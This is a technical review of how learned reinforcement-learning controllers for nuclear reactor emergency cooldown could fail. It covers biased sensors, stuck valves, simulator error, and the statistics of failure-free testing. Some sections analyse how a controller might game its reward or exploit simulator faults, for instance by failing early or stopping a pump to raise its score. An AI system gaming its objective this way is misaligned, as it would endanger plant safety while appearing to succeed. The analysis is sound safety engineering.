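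Falling pressure can also produce a bias. A pressuriser level gauge compares the water in the tank with the water in a separate, filled tube. If the pressure drops quickly, dissolved gas can bubble out and push water from the tube, which makes the gauge read high. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-54* (1992) reports vendor calculations that this error could reach about 40% of full scale in some accidents. With an error that large, a pressuriser 30% full would appear 70% full, which is still inside Lee's permitted range. Since an aggressive cooldown is meant to lower the pressure, the controller could help cause the error itself, though a slower drop in pressure would probably cause a smaller error.

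Something similar happened at Sequoyah Unit 1 in Tennessee in 1997, while the reactor was in cold shutdown. The NRC's *Information Notice 97-83* (1997) describes how a pressure drop displaced about 4.6 metres of water from a gauge's tube just before operators began draining the pressuriser. The gauge followed the falling level for a while, then stayed at 38% as the water kept draining. The usual difference between this gauge and a second one had reversed, but the crew did not recognise the warning. A member of the next crew eventually noticed the steady reading, and the core remained covered throughout.

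Sensors can also be too slow. In 1991, the owner of the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey found that seven of eight pressure sensors in one system responded more slowly than required. According to an NRC notice, devices installed to damp pressure fluctuations had slowed them. A controller trained on instant readings may keep correcting an error that its last action has already fixed.

Comparing physically linked quantities is a better check than comparing two copies of one gauge. At the Zion plant in Illinois, also in 1997, an operator questioned why the level trends in two connected tanks did not match. This led the crew to discover a gas bubble in the top of the reactor vessel, and refilling that space took about 26 cubic metres of water. Software could make the same comparison continuously.

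Emergency procedures already have operators check more than one reading. The NRC says the procedures tell operators to check the vessel level, the margin to boiling and the pressure trend before stopping injection. A 1996 review of Combustion Engineering's guidelines found that they never require a safety action based only on the trend of a single reading. The 2026 cooldown controller's only measurement is the cooling rate, so it has no other reading to check it against. The second instrument must also be reliable. At Diablo Canyon in California, staff had not made the required corrections to the vessel level system since its installation, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-25* (1997).

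### Valves and pumps that do not respond

At Three Mile Island, closed valves kept auxiliary feedwater from reaching the steam generators, which began to dry out within about two minutes. Operators opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. Lee's policy receives the condition of the auxiliary feedwater pump and its valve as inputs, but not the flow. If another valve in the line were shut, both inputs could look normal, and only the falling water level in the steam generator would reveal the problem.

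A status signal can also show what a piece of equipment was commanded to do instead of its actual state. TMIA explains that the relief valve's light showed that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. In a simulator without stuck valves, the command and the real position always match, so training there does not teach a policy to tell them apart.

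The accident may jam equipment. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-14* (1995) warned that certain valves for recirculating water from the containment sump were susceptible to pressure locking, in which trapped pressure holds a valve shut. Testing each valve separately in normal conditions could miss this fault.

Simulations can include some of these failures, such as the stuck drain valve in the test of the KAIST prototype. Venkataraman (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a controller with incomplete observations can tolerate little change in the system, and proposed adding random disturbances to the control commands during training. Larger disturbances made the controller more tolerant but its performance somewhat worse. The demonstration used two simple examples, and the disturbances resemble a valve that moves slightly off its command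 more than one that stays stuck for an hour.

Software can detect a stuck dump valve by checking whether the steam pressure falls after a command to open. If it does not, the controller should raise an alarm and hand over control instead of commanding the valve to open further. A stuck valve also causes trouble for a PID controller, because its accumulated error keeps growing and can cause a large overcorrection when the valve comes free. A policy without memory avoids this problem because it does not accumulate error.

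### Valves that move too often

A controller can also damage a working valve by moving it constantly. Lee observes that frequent operation ages components and gives them more chances to fail. He counted valve movements during start-up but not for the emergency controller, which makes a decision every second. That controller's published reward includes no penalty for moving valves.

Soft actor-critic could make the problem worse if engineers left its random choice of actions switched on. Suppose each command varied independently around its average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Successive commands would differ by about 2.3 points, and over a 98-minute cooldown this would add up to

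5,880 × 2.3 ≈ 13,500 percentage points

or about 135 full strokes from closed to open. A real valve would be too slow to follow every command, but its drive would keep reversing.

Switching off the random choice removes this source of wear. Designers can also make the controller ignore very small corrections, limit the valve's speed, or penalize movement in the reward. All of these slow the response a little, so tests of the cooling rate should include them. Counting reversals and total travel in each run would reveal the problem long before a valve wore out.

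### Rewards that favour the wrong action

A controller can learn to score well without doing what its designers intended. Adelard notes many cases in which AI systems reached their goals in ways nobody had anticipated. The overshoot in the cooldown study is a mild example, because the controller could earn more reward by spending some time above the limit.

Lee's emergency reward may contain a larger loophole. It is never positive, so every extra second tends to lower the total, and he describes no separate penalty for leaving the permitted band. A run that fails early could therefore score higher than one that succeeds. Successful runs scored above about −65 over 98 minutes, an average loss of at most about 0.011 per second. Even at three times that rate, a run that failed after ten minutes would score only about −20. His controller did complete its test, so either the controller did not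 learn to fail early or the reward included a penalty he does not mention.

The reward also leaves out things the plant needs later. It depends only on temperature and pressure, and the episode ends when residual heat removal can begin, so a controller is not penalized for reaching that point with an almost empty feedwater tank. Coolant injection tends to keep the pressure up, so stopping a working pump could improve the score for a while as the circuit loses coolant. These are inferences from the published design, and Lee did not observe either behaviour.

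Discounting can hide such costs even when the reward includes them. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one decision per second, a penalty ten minutes away counts for

0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

of its full value, so training would almost ignore a steam generator that runs dry in ten minutes. With the same factor and a decision every 12 seconds, as in the 2026 cooldown study, the penalty would count for 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. Designers should choose the discount factor and the time step together, with the slowest important consequence in mind.

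The simplest test for reward exploitation is to score every run twice, once with the training reward and once against the safety requirements. A run that scores well on the reward but badly on safety points to a fault in the reward. The safety score should include the water left at the end of the run and the condition of the equipment.

### Conflicts between rules and the learned controller

Lee's emergency system divides the equipment between if-then rules and the learned policy, but both affect the same quantities. For example, the rules switch the pressuriser heaters, while the policy sets the spray that counteracts them. The rules also start and stop the auxiliary feedwater pump, and the policy adjusts the valve after it.

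The rules and the policy also both control safety injection. The rules issue an injection signal, while the policy can switch the pump and its valve on or off, and Lee does not explain which command takes priority. If a rule started the pump because pressure was low and the policy stopped it because the pressuriser level was high, the pump could switch on and off repeatedly, or one command could override the other without any indication. Lee reports no such conflict, but one successful test is unlikely to reveal it.

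The policy's inputs include the condition of the equipment that the rules control, so it can learn to work around the rules present in training. If engineers later change a threshold in those rules, what the policy learned may no longer work. They would need to retest the rules and policy together after changing either.

Giving each component a single controller, or a written order of priority, would prevent direct contradictions. Separate thresholds for switching on and off prevent rapid switching. For example, according to Anderson, one bank of heaters at Three Mile Island switched on at 14.82 MPa and off at 14.96 MPa, so pressure changes between those values did not switch the heaters on or off.

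### Manipulated inputs

Research on neural networks in other fields has repeatedly found that small, deliberately chosen changes to the inputs can do far more harm than random noise of the same size, so passing a noise test is poor evidence of security. The submarine reactor study went somewhat further by training one controller with unfavourable temperature errors, but this does not show how the controller would respond to a deliberate attack.

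Nuclear plants keep their administrative computers separate from the systems that control the plant. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, says there may still be a weak link between the two and describes cyber security as a growing concern in nuclear process control. A learned controller's stored weights need protection as well as its sensor signals, because anyone who can change the weights can change the controller's behaviour.

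Checking whether signals are physically consistent with each other also helps here, since an isolated false reading may be inconsistent with readings from the rest of the plant. Bye also recommends confinement, which means restricting a controller to a small, known set of inputs and outputs and having backup safety systems to limit the consequences if it fails. A controller that can stop the safety injection pump does not fit this scheme well, because it can disable part of its own backup.

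### Faults in the computer that runs the network

A network accepts any number as input, so ordinary software mistakes can make it behave strangely. Lee's controller was trained with pressure in kg/cm². If a plant computer supplied the pressure in MPa, a reading of 80 would become 7.8, and the controller would respond as if the circuit had lost nine-tenths of its pressure. Swapping two inputs could be just as harmful without triggering an error message.

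Hardware faults can change the network's weights. In the usual 32-bit format, one wrong bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. The network would then probably drive one or more outputs to an extreme. A frozen computer may cause a less obvious failure by holding the last valve position while plant conditions change.

Engineers already have good tools for most of these faults. A policy with about 5,600 weights takes up 22 kilobytes, so a computer can check the whole file for changes before every action. A separate timer can detect a frozen program. Bye writes that engineers can, to some extent, validate that a conventional machine-learning model gives the same output for the same input, so the computer can also run stored test cases and compare the answers.

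Duplicate computers protect against a broken chip but not against a mistake in the software they share. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can prove that certain errors, such as division by zero, will never occur. Adelard considers this analysis applicable to AI software, but it can't show that the controller's weights produce safe actions.

### From a biased signal to a missed deadline

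Several of these failures can combine without any of them looking serious at first. In an example with illustrative figures, a plant has a small leak, its high-pressure injection has failed, and its controller, unlike Lee's, receives the feedwater flow. The cooldown starts on time, from 260 °C at 50 °C per hour, and the plant must reach 170 °C within 110 minutes.

The accident has left the feedwater flow sensor reading 25% high. The steam generators boil off 30 kg of water per second, so the controller adjusts the feedwater valve until the sensor reads 30 kg/s, when the true flow is 24 kg/s. A rule is meant to start a standby pump if the flow falls below 27 kg/s, but it uses the same sensor, so the pump doesn't start.

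| Minutes after the cooldown starts | What happens in the plant | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The steam generators lose 6 kg of water per second | Holds the cooling rate at 50 °C per hour |
| 50 | They have lost 18 tonnes, and their tubes begin to uncover at 218 °C | Opens the dump valve further as cooling slows |
| 110 | The coolant is still at 193 °C, after cooling at only 25 °C per hour | Misses the deadline with the valve fully open |
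| 166 | The coolant reaches 170 °C | Finishes 56 minutes late |

The table is optimistic because it is based on cooling at 25 °C per hour, which the plant may not be able to sustain as the remaining water boils away. If the policy was trained only with healthy steam generators, its response after 50 minutes would also be an extrapolation. The delay could be harmless with a very small leak, but a larger leak could uncover the core before low-pressure injection starts.

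The cooling rate stays within its limit for the first 50 minutes, so a monitor that checked only this limit would find nothing wrong. The flow signals indicate that as much water enters the steam generators as leaves them, but after ten minutes the level shows that 3.6 tonnes are missing, a fifth of what the generators can lose before their tubes uncover. Comparing flow with level at that point would leave 40 minutes to start the standby pump.

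## Whether the simulator represents the plant

Evidence about an accident controller has to come mostly from simulation. Nobody can open a leak in a working power reactor to test a controller, and training takes many failed attempts. Lee's emergency controller needed more than 800 episodes. Ordinary operating records are no substitute for simulation. In work on semi-autonomous control of Purdue University's research reactor, Chatzidakis (2026) can monitor about 2,000 parameters, but warns that a shortage of abnormal data can limit what a learning system achieves.

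Because the policy is trained and tested in the same simulator, an error in the simulator affects both. If steam condenses too easily in the simulator, the policy learns to rely on this and still passes the test. More runs in the same simulator cannot reveal the error, because they don't compare the results with a real plant.

### Types of simulator

Simulators trade physical detail for speed, and training needs speed.

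| Type | What it computes | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced-order model | A few equations, or a neural network, fitted to the output of a more detailed code | A fraction of a second per step |
| Compact simulator | Simplified physics for the whole plant, with its main pumps, valves and controls | Usually faster than real time |
| Full-scope training simulator | Every system that operators can see or control, connected to a replica control room | Real time, so that crews can practise |
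| System code | Flow, boiling and heat transfer in a network of pipes and vessels, divided into many small volumes | Minutes to days per accident |

The NRC's system codes, RELAP5 and TRACE, and the Korean code MARS treat water and steam as separate fluids and solve equations for the mass, momentum and energy of both in each volume. MAAP, from the power industry's research institute EPRI, uses simpler flow equations, so it runs faster and can follow an accident through to core melting.

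Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, wanted to train a controller on SAM, a system code for advanced reactors, but simulating one manoeuvre took days. Even at one day each, 800 episodes in sequence would take more than two years. They therefore fitted a reduced-order model to SAM's output and trained the controller on that, keeping only every fifth time step. The controller's task was to follow changes in electricity demand, and a model fitted only to such manoeuvres contains no information about a leak.

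A fitted model also adds its own error to that of the code it imitates. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) reports both errors for PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor. A digital twin is a simulator updated with live measurements. The Purdue team measured the flow of neutrons at the edge of the core by irradiating more than 60 gold foils there. They compared the results with a detailed physics code and with a neural network trained to imitate that code.

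| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Physics code against the foils | 6.75% |
| Neural network against the physics code, over the whole core | 3.62% |
| Neural network against the foils | 17.81% |

The last figure is well above the sum of the other two. One likely reason is that the network matched the code worst where there were few neutrons, including at the edges of the modelled region, with local differences of up to 70%. A network can therefore match a better code well on average and still match reality poorly in the places that matter.

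### How engineers validate an accident code

Engineers usually start by having a panel of specialists list the phenomena in each phase of an accident and rank them by their effect on a chosen result, such as peak cladding temperature. For a small leak with failed injection, the leak flow and the heat transfer in the steam generators would rank high.

Separate-effect tests measure one phenomenon at a time, such as boiling water escaping through a nozzle. Integral test facilities reproduce the whole primary circuit, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. BETHSY, a French facility, had three loops at full height but about a hundredth of a plant's volume.

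To keep events on the same timescale, the designers of such a facility divide the coolant mass M, the heater power and the leak area A by the same factor N. If G is the leak flow per unit area, the time to drain the circuit does not change:

t = (M/N) / (G·A/N) = M / (G·A)

Other effects are distorted at small scale. A pipe with a hundredth of the flow area has a tenth of the diameter, so each litre of water touches ten times as much wall, and the walls absorb and lose too much heat. Engineers therefore check a code against facilities of several sizes before they rely on it for a full-sized plant.

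Analysts also use the experiments to give each uncertain quantity a range. They run the code many times with values drawn from these ranges and report a bound on the result instead of a single number. The next section explains how many runs such a bound needs.

### Natural circulation after a small leak

Once operators stop the coolant pumps, hot water rises from the core, cools in the steam generator tubes and sinks back. As coolant drains away, steam bubbles form in the rising water and at first speed up the flow. The flow later weakens as steam collects at the top of the tubes. Eventually only steam enters the tubes, where it condenses, and the water runs back towards the core.

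The dump valves cool the primary circuit through these tubes. A simulator that moves from one stage to the next too early or too late will give the wrong response to a valve movement. Many models also combine thousands of tubes into one. In experiments at the Large Scale Test Facility in Japan, water flowed forwards in some tubes and backwards in others, which a single average tube cannot reproduce.

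The Purdue team published a comparison for a much easier case of natural circulation, the open pool that cools PUR-1. Their simulated temperatures near the surface differed from those measured in an earlier experiment by an average of 1.37%. However, the pool warmed only from 26.2 °C to 27.2 °C in five hours. If the percentage refers to degrees Celsius, the average error was about 0.37 °C, more than a third of the warming. A model that held the pool at its five-hour average temperature would have had a smaller error, about 0.95%. Anyone judging a cooldown simulator should likewise compare its errors with the temperature change it has to predict, not with the total temperature.

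### Why validation for a procedure may not cover a policy

Engineers mostly validate codes for actions specified in advance. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency compared codes from many countries using a BETHSY test that combined a 2-inch break and failed high-pressure injection with a late, full opening of the steam dump valves. If a code reproduces this test well, that is good evidence that the code can predict the same manoeuvre in a plant, but much weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of a policy that adjusts feedwater and steam release every second in a pattern no experimenter has tried.

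Training also favours policies that benefit from the simulator's mistakes. For any policy π,

score in the simulator = score in the plant + e(π)

where e(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. If engineers fix the procedure first, this error is about as likely to make it look worse as better. Training, however, searches for the highest simulator score, so it tends to find policies with a large positive error.

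Suppose that 100 candidate policies would all take the same time to cool the real plant, and that the simulator's estimates of that time have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. On average, the policy that looks fastest will seem about 12.5 minutes faster than it is, which is more than the ten minutes gained by cooling at the limit in the earlier example. Errors for similar policies are usually correlated, which reduces the effect, but training can try far more than 100 policies, which increases it.

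This could happen, hypothetically, in a cooldown. Cold feedwater condenses some of the steam in a steam generator, which lowers the pressure and cools the primary circuit. In a simulator that assumes instant mixing, a short burst of feedwater lowers the pressure at once. A policy such as Lee's, which sets the feedwater valve every second, could learn to use many bursts. In the plant, the water would mix more slowly. The policy might send several more bursts before the first took full effect, and so exceed the cooling-rate limit.

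A policy could also exploit numerical faults in the simulator. The teaching simulator that Kim and Kim used, for instance, became unstable at high speed. If a simulator produces false cooling just before it fails, training could reward a policy for causing the failure.

Designers can reduce the problem by allowing only valve movements that an operator might make, because the validation is more likely to cover those movements. They can also record every condition the policy reaches and mark those outside the range of the experiments. A high score that depends on the marked conditions deserves little trust until someone has checked the physics.

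### Varying the simulator during training

*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, gives two reasons why a policy may do worse on a real machine than in simulation. The simulator may have the physics wrong, or the machine may drift while the simulator stays the same. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's parameters from one training episode to the next. The survey cites two groups that used it to move policies from simulation to real accelerators with little or no further training.

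For a cooldown controller, each training episode could use a different leak flow, decay heat and dump valve capacity. The policy would then learn to do well on average over the range of these values. The ranges could come from code validation, which already produces them for the uncertain quantities. Seoung and Lee used the same leak in every training episode.

Feedback compensates for some parameter errors, such as a dump valve that passes less steam than the simulated one, but it can't do so once the valve is fully open. If the plant cools 10% more slowly throughout as a result, a 98-minute cooldown takes about 109 minutes.

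Parameter variation cannot supply physics that the simulator lacks. For example, a model with a single average tube cannot produce forward and backward flow at once, whatever its settings. The range of variation has to be wide enough, but a policy trained over a very wide range may act too cautiously in every plant because it has to suit very different ones. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* trained a fusion controller with varied starting plasma temperatures and with initial magnet coil currents changed by up to 100 amperes either way, and the controller still lost precision outside its training range.

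In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learned controllers had smaller errors than PID controllers as the researchers added more noise to the power readings. The noise didn't change how the simulated reactor responded, so this result doesn't show whether the simulator represents the plant. A University of Michigan news release about a similar controller, *reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025), includes the caveat that the technique needs extensive validation in more complex and realistic conditions before anyone uses it.

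Engineers can also fit the simulator to measurements from the real plant, or continue training the policy on the plant itself. Neither is possible for an accident that has not happened, but ordinary shutdowns could supply data on how the dump valves and steam generators respond. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) proposes a model for a salt-cooled reactor that adapts during operation. This suits slow changes such as ageing, but a leak changes the plant within minutes, and the model would have to adapt using readings that the accident may have distorted.

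### Testing on an independent code

Engineers can train a policy on a fast simulator and test it on a system code that another team built. During testing, the policy can't benefit from features that only the fast simulator has, such as instant mixing. System codes are slow, but this matters much less for testing than for training, since 100 runs that each take a day would finish in ten days on ten computers.

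The second code has to be truly independent of the first. MARS inherited much of its physics from RELAP5, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. Sun and colleagues' reduced-order model is not independent of SAM either, because it was built from data that SAM produced. Even codes from separate teams often rely on the same experiments, so they may share the gaps in those experiments.

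Running a PID controller on both codes would make the comparison more informative. If both controllers do slightly worse on the second code, the codes probably just differ. If the learned policy does much worse and the PID controller does not, the policy has probably exploited a feature of its training simulator. Engineers would then know which physics to look up in the experimental record. If neither controller's performance changes, the result is evidence for the policy, but both codes could still be wrong in the same way.

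### Connecting the control computer

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects the real control equipment to a simulator that runs in real time. It can reveal late signals, wrong units and slow valves, which ordinary simulations often leave out.

El-Genk and Schriener (2026), in *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture*, came close to such a test with a proposed sodium-cooled microreactor. They trained soft actor-critic policies to move its control rods during start-up, using a digital twin as the plant. Of 25 training runs, including five for troubleshooting, six produced successful policies, 13 in all. They then put the policies into a software version of a programmable logic controller, the kind of computer that operates industrial equipment. The controller read the twin's signals over a network every 50 milliseconds. In the results they describe, the reactor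 settled at 9.8, 9.93 and 10.02 MW, against a target of 10 MW.

The same set-up exposed a serious weakness in networks that the team had earlier trained on recorded start-ups. These had predicted rod positions very accurately in offline tests, but when one of them controlled the twin, the power levelled off at 6.37 MW. Others reached 10 MW but raised the power too quickly. A small error in rod position changed the power, so the network received readings unlike those in its training data and made further errors. This is good evidence for testing a controller in a closed loop, where its actions affect its next readings, although an ordinary closed-loop simulation would probably have revealed the fault too.

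The test provides little evidence about whether the twin matches a real reactor. It used the same twin as training, the twin's signals contained no sensor noise, and the controller ran on an ordinary Linux server. A stronger test for a cooldown controller would use the plant's own type of control computer, a real dump valve, and a different simulator from the one used in training.

### Trials on a test reactor

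Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a trial, run with Purdue and the University of Illinois, in which the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the power of PUR-1, a real research reactor in Indiana. Working from Idaho, they first used an ordinary digital control loop to move an auxiliary rod, then added a reinforcement learning model. The system made small corrections to keep the power steady, while the reactor's safety systems retained final control. The announcement gives no figures for how accurately the system held the power, or how it compared with the ordinary loop.

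The Purdue team has published accuracy figures for its digital twin, though not from that trial. Over two cycles of start-up, operation at up to 65% power and shutdown, the twin's predicted power differed from the measured power by an average of 9.2%, which just met the team's goal of more than 90% accuracy. The team suspects that the difference came from errors in the assumed effect of each control rod and errors passed from one model to the next. The twin was designed to forecast 10 seconds ahead, whereas a cooldown simulator has to stay accurate for well over an hour.

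Such trials test a controller with real sensors, actuators and communication delays. In separate tests at PUR-1, encrypting and sending up to 2,000 signals took about 390 milliseconds on average. That delay would hardly matter to Seoung and Lee's controller, which acts every 12 seconds, but it would take up a large part of the interval between decisions for Lee's controller, which acts every second.

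PUR-1 cannot reproduce the accident because it has no pressurised circuit to leak and no steam generators to cool it. According to Tomorrow's World Today's *U.S.'s Only All-Digital Nuclear Reactor Begins Advanced Testing*, its power would run about ten microwave ovens, or roughly 10 kW. An hour after a trip, a power reactor rated at 2,800 MW of heat still produces about 40 MW of decay heat, about 4,000 times PUR-1's full power. Enlit World's *First digital twin of a nuclear reactor* describes a digital twin of Idaho State University's AGN-201 reactor, which is even less powerful, at 5 watts.

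An integral test facility would be a closer match than either reactor. It can combine a leak, boiling under pressure and working steam generators, and its staff can switch off the electric heaters if the controller fails. They could run the cooldown first with prescribed valve movements and then with the learned policy in control. If the simulator predicted the first run well and the second badly, the policy would have taken the facility outside the conditions for which the simulator is reliable.

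## How many tests are needed and how to search for failures

Even if a simulator matched the plant perfectly, a few successful runs could be luck. The number of runs needed to rule out luck depends mainly on how rare a failure the designers want to exclude.

### The failure-free test formula

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of the accidents it would meet. It then has a probability of 1 − p of handling one randomly chosen accident, and (1 − p)ⁿ of handling n in a row. If p is large, a long series of successes is unlikely. Testers can therefore reject every value of p that would make the series less likely than 1 − C, where C is the confidence they want. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

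n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence and for small p, the number of runs needed is close to 3/p, so ruling out a failure probability ten times smaller takes about ten times as many runs. The times in the table assume that ten computers work in parallel and that, as earlier, each run takes 24 minutes on a fast simulator or one day on a system code.

| Failure probability to exclude | Failure-free runs at 95% confidence | Time on a fast simulator | Time on a system code |
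|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 1 hour | 3 days |
| 0.05 | 59 | 2 hours | 6 days |
| 0.01 | 299 | 12 hours | 30 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 5 days | 300 days |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 50 days | 8 years |

Seoung and colleagues ran each of their cooldown controllers ten times under nominal conditions. At 95% confidence, even ten successes in ten runs would rule out only failure probabilities above about 26%. One successful run, such as Lee's loss-of-coolant test, rules out only those above 95%.

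Testers can allow for failures, but they have to decide how many before testing starts. To rule out a failure probability of 0.05, they need 93 runs if they will accept one failure and 124 if they will accept two. Suppose they plan 59 runs, see one failure and then add 34 more runs to reach 93. A controller that fails 5% of the time now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from about 5% to 7.5%.

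### Wilks's 59 runs

Reactor analysts already use the number 59. *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from the Spanish nuclear regulator, traces it to a problem in industrial quality control that the American mathematician Samuel Wilks solved in 1941. The German company GRS began applying his method to reactor accidents in the late 1980s.

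The analyst draws the uncertain inputs at random, runs the accident code 59 times and takes the highest peak cladding temperature. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If the highest result is below 1,204 °C, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible results are below that temperature. Engineers call this a 95/95 statement. Much of the method's appeal is that it works for any distribution of results.

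Many safety analyses have several limits, and meeting each one at the 95/95 level does not guarantee meeting them all at that level. If a controller breaks the cooling-rate, pressure and level limits in 4% of runs each, and never two at once, it fails in 12% of runs. Mendizábal Sanz avoids this problem by combining the limits into one number. For a cooldown, the analyst could divide each result by its limit and keep the largest ratio, which must stay below 1.

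A 95/95 statement still allows the limit to be broken in one accident in 20. Showing that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 500 times as many runs. A 95/95 statement can be enough in a reactor analysis because other parts of the analysis are cautious. US rules, for example, require analysts to cover the plausible range of break sizes instead of averaging over it. A controller's probability of failure on demand includes no such caution unless someone adds it.

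A wide margin in all 59 runs does not justify a stronger claim, even though the method tends to overestimate the temperature. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) reports that, in a test on a bell curve, the method put the 95th percentile about 41% too high. But a controller's rare failures may have a different cause from its ordinary variation. If a temperature sensor sticks in one accident in 100, there is a 55% chance that none of the 59 runs includes a stuck sensor, in which case the margin in those runs does not show what would happen with one.

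### What the formula assumes

The formula holds only if testers draw the runs independently from the operational profile, judge each run correctly and keep the controller unchanged. All three conditions are harder to meet for a rare accident than for everyday operation.

Repeating a run in a deterministic simulator does not count as a new test, so testers have to draw the break size, timing and faults at random for each run. Even then, all the runs share any error in the simulator.

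The operational profile is a bigger problem because too few real accidents have occurred to measure it. Suppose a controller fails in 0.1% of ordinary small leaks and in half of the leaks that also disable a feedwater pump. If testers assume that 1% of leaks disable the pump, they will estimate an overall failure probability of about 0.6%. If the true share is 10%, the failure probability is 5.1%, and running more tests from the wrong profile would not reveal the error.

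A pass criterion that misses some failures weakens the conclusion testers can draw from clean runs. If they check only the final temperature and pressure, and this catches half of the real failures, 299 clean runs rule out failure probabilities above about 0.02 instead of 0.01. Testers can check the criterion by applying it to recordings of runs they know failed.

### What survives retraining

Changing the controller invalidates its count of failure-free tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make this argument about ordinary programs in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the program for a long time without a failure.

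The argument is stronger for a neural network because retraining can change every weight, whereas a programmer who corrects one line of code can often show which functions it affects. Engineers can compare the old and new policies' commands on recorded readings, but small differences may grow once each policy's actions affect the readings it receives next.

The safety requirements, the operational profile and the experiments that support the simulator remain valid after retraining because they do not depend on the policy's weights. Engineers can also rerun every accident in which the old policy failed. But if they trained the new policy on those accidents, its success in them is weak evidence about other accidents, so the new test count needs freshly drawn runs.

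Testing several versions of a controller makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. A controller that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If a team retrains it ten times without improving it, and tests each version on new runs, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. A report on the successful test should therefore include all the earlier versions that failed.

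### Why testing cannot support very strong claims

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers computers that control aircraft. If the chance of failure on a 10-hour flight must be one in a billion, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years on average to see one failure.

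Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from how fast the rate fell as programmers removed faults. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended this trend to the required reliability and found that discovering the last fault, the 23rd, would take about 340,000 years.

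Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route. If someone with no prior knowledge sees a program run for t hours without failing, the program has only an even chance of running for another t hours:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t / (t + t) = 1/2

Supporting a claim of a billion hours would therefore take about a billion hours of testing. Better statistical methods would not help much, because the problem is a lack of evidence.

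Neither argument rules out useful tests of a cooldown controller. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. In their example, a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, so testing would take about 1.3 years instead of more than a million. They add that few real-time systems are like this. An emergency controller benefits similarly, because years may pass between demands in the plant while a simulated demand takes minutes.

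### Modest targets and earlier evidence

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the plant so that it never depends on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines that rule out assuming a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The cooldown targets discussed earlier, failure probabilities between 0.1 and 0.01, need only 29 to 299 failure-free runs.

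With fast simulation, a team could easily run 300,000 cooldowns, but any stronger claim based on them would depend almost entirely on the simulator and the operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious approach that assumes the system fails whenever a key assumption is wrong. If designers see a 2% chance that the profile is seriously wrong, they cannot claim a failure probability below 0.02 on this basis, even after 300,000 runs without a failure. To lower this limit, they would have to study accidents and equipment faults instead of running more tests.

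Bayesian methods let testers combine new runs with earlier evidence. They start with a probability distribution for p and update it after each run. If they begin by treating every value of p as equally likely, their confidence that p is below some value p₀ after n clean runs is

1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

This requires 58 runs, one fewer than the earlier formula gives. The method saves many runs only if the testers start with good reasons to expect a low failure probability.

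Experts rarely know enough to specify a whole distribution. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) looks for ways to reason cautiously from a simpler statement. Suppose an expert is 95% sure that a controller fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and has no opinion about the remaining 5%. At worst, there is a 5% chance that the controller always fails, which makes the overall chance of failure about 0.051. But a controller that always fails could not pass a single run, so after 299 clean runs, the most pessimistic distribution that fits the expert's statement gives a chance of failure on the next demand of about 0.0011. Someone who began with no opinion would put it at 1/301, or 0.0033.

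That threefold gain depends on the expert having good grounds for the 95%. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process is enough to justify it, because even after five successes in five projects, the next would still have a one-in-seven chance of failing. Learned controllers may have a worse record. In El-Genk and Schriener's microreactor work, most training runs produced no successful policy. A team using such a method should have little confidence in a new policy until that policy has passed its own tests.

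### Testing a reactor's protection software

The largest nuclear example is *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, work for the NRC by Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017). They tested a digital system that controls and protects an experimental water loop in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. They took accident sequences from the reactor's risk model, including which components fail in each. They then varied details such as the timing of the failures and used RELAP5 to calculate the resulting pressures, temperatures and flows. A test computer fed these values to the real protection system as signals and recorded whether it tripped.

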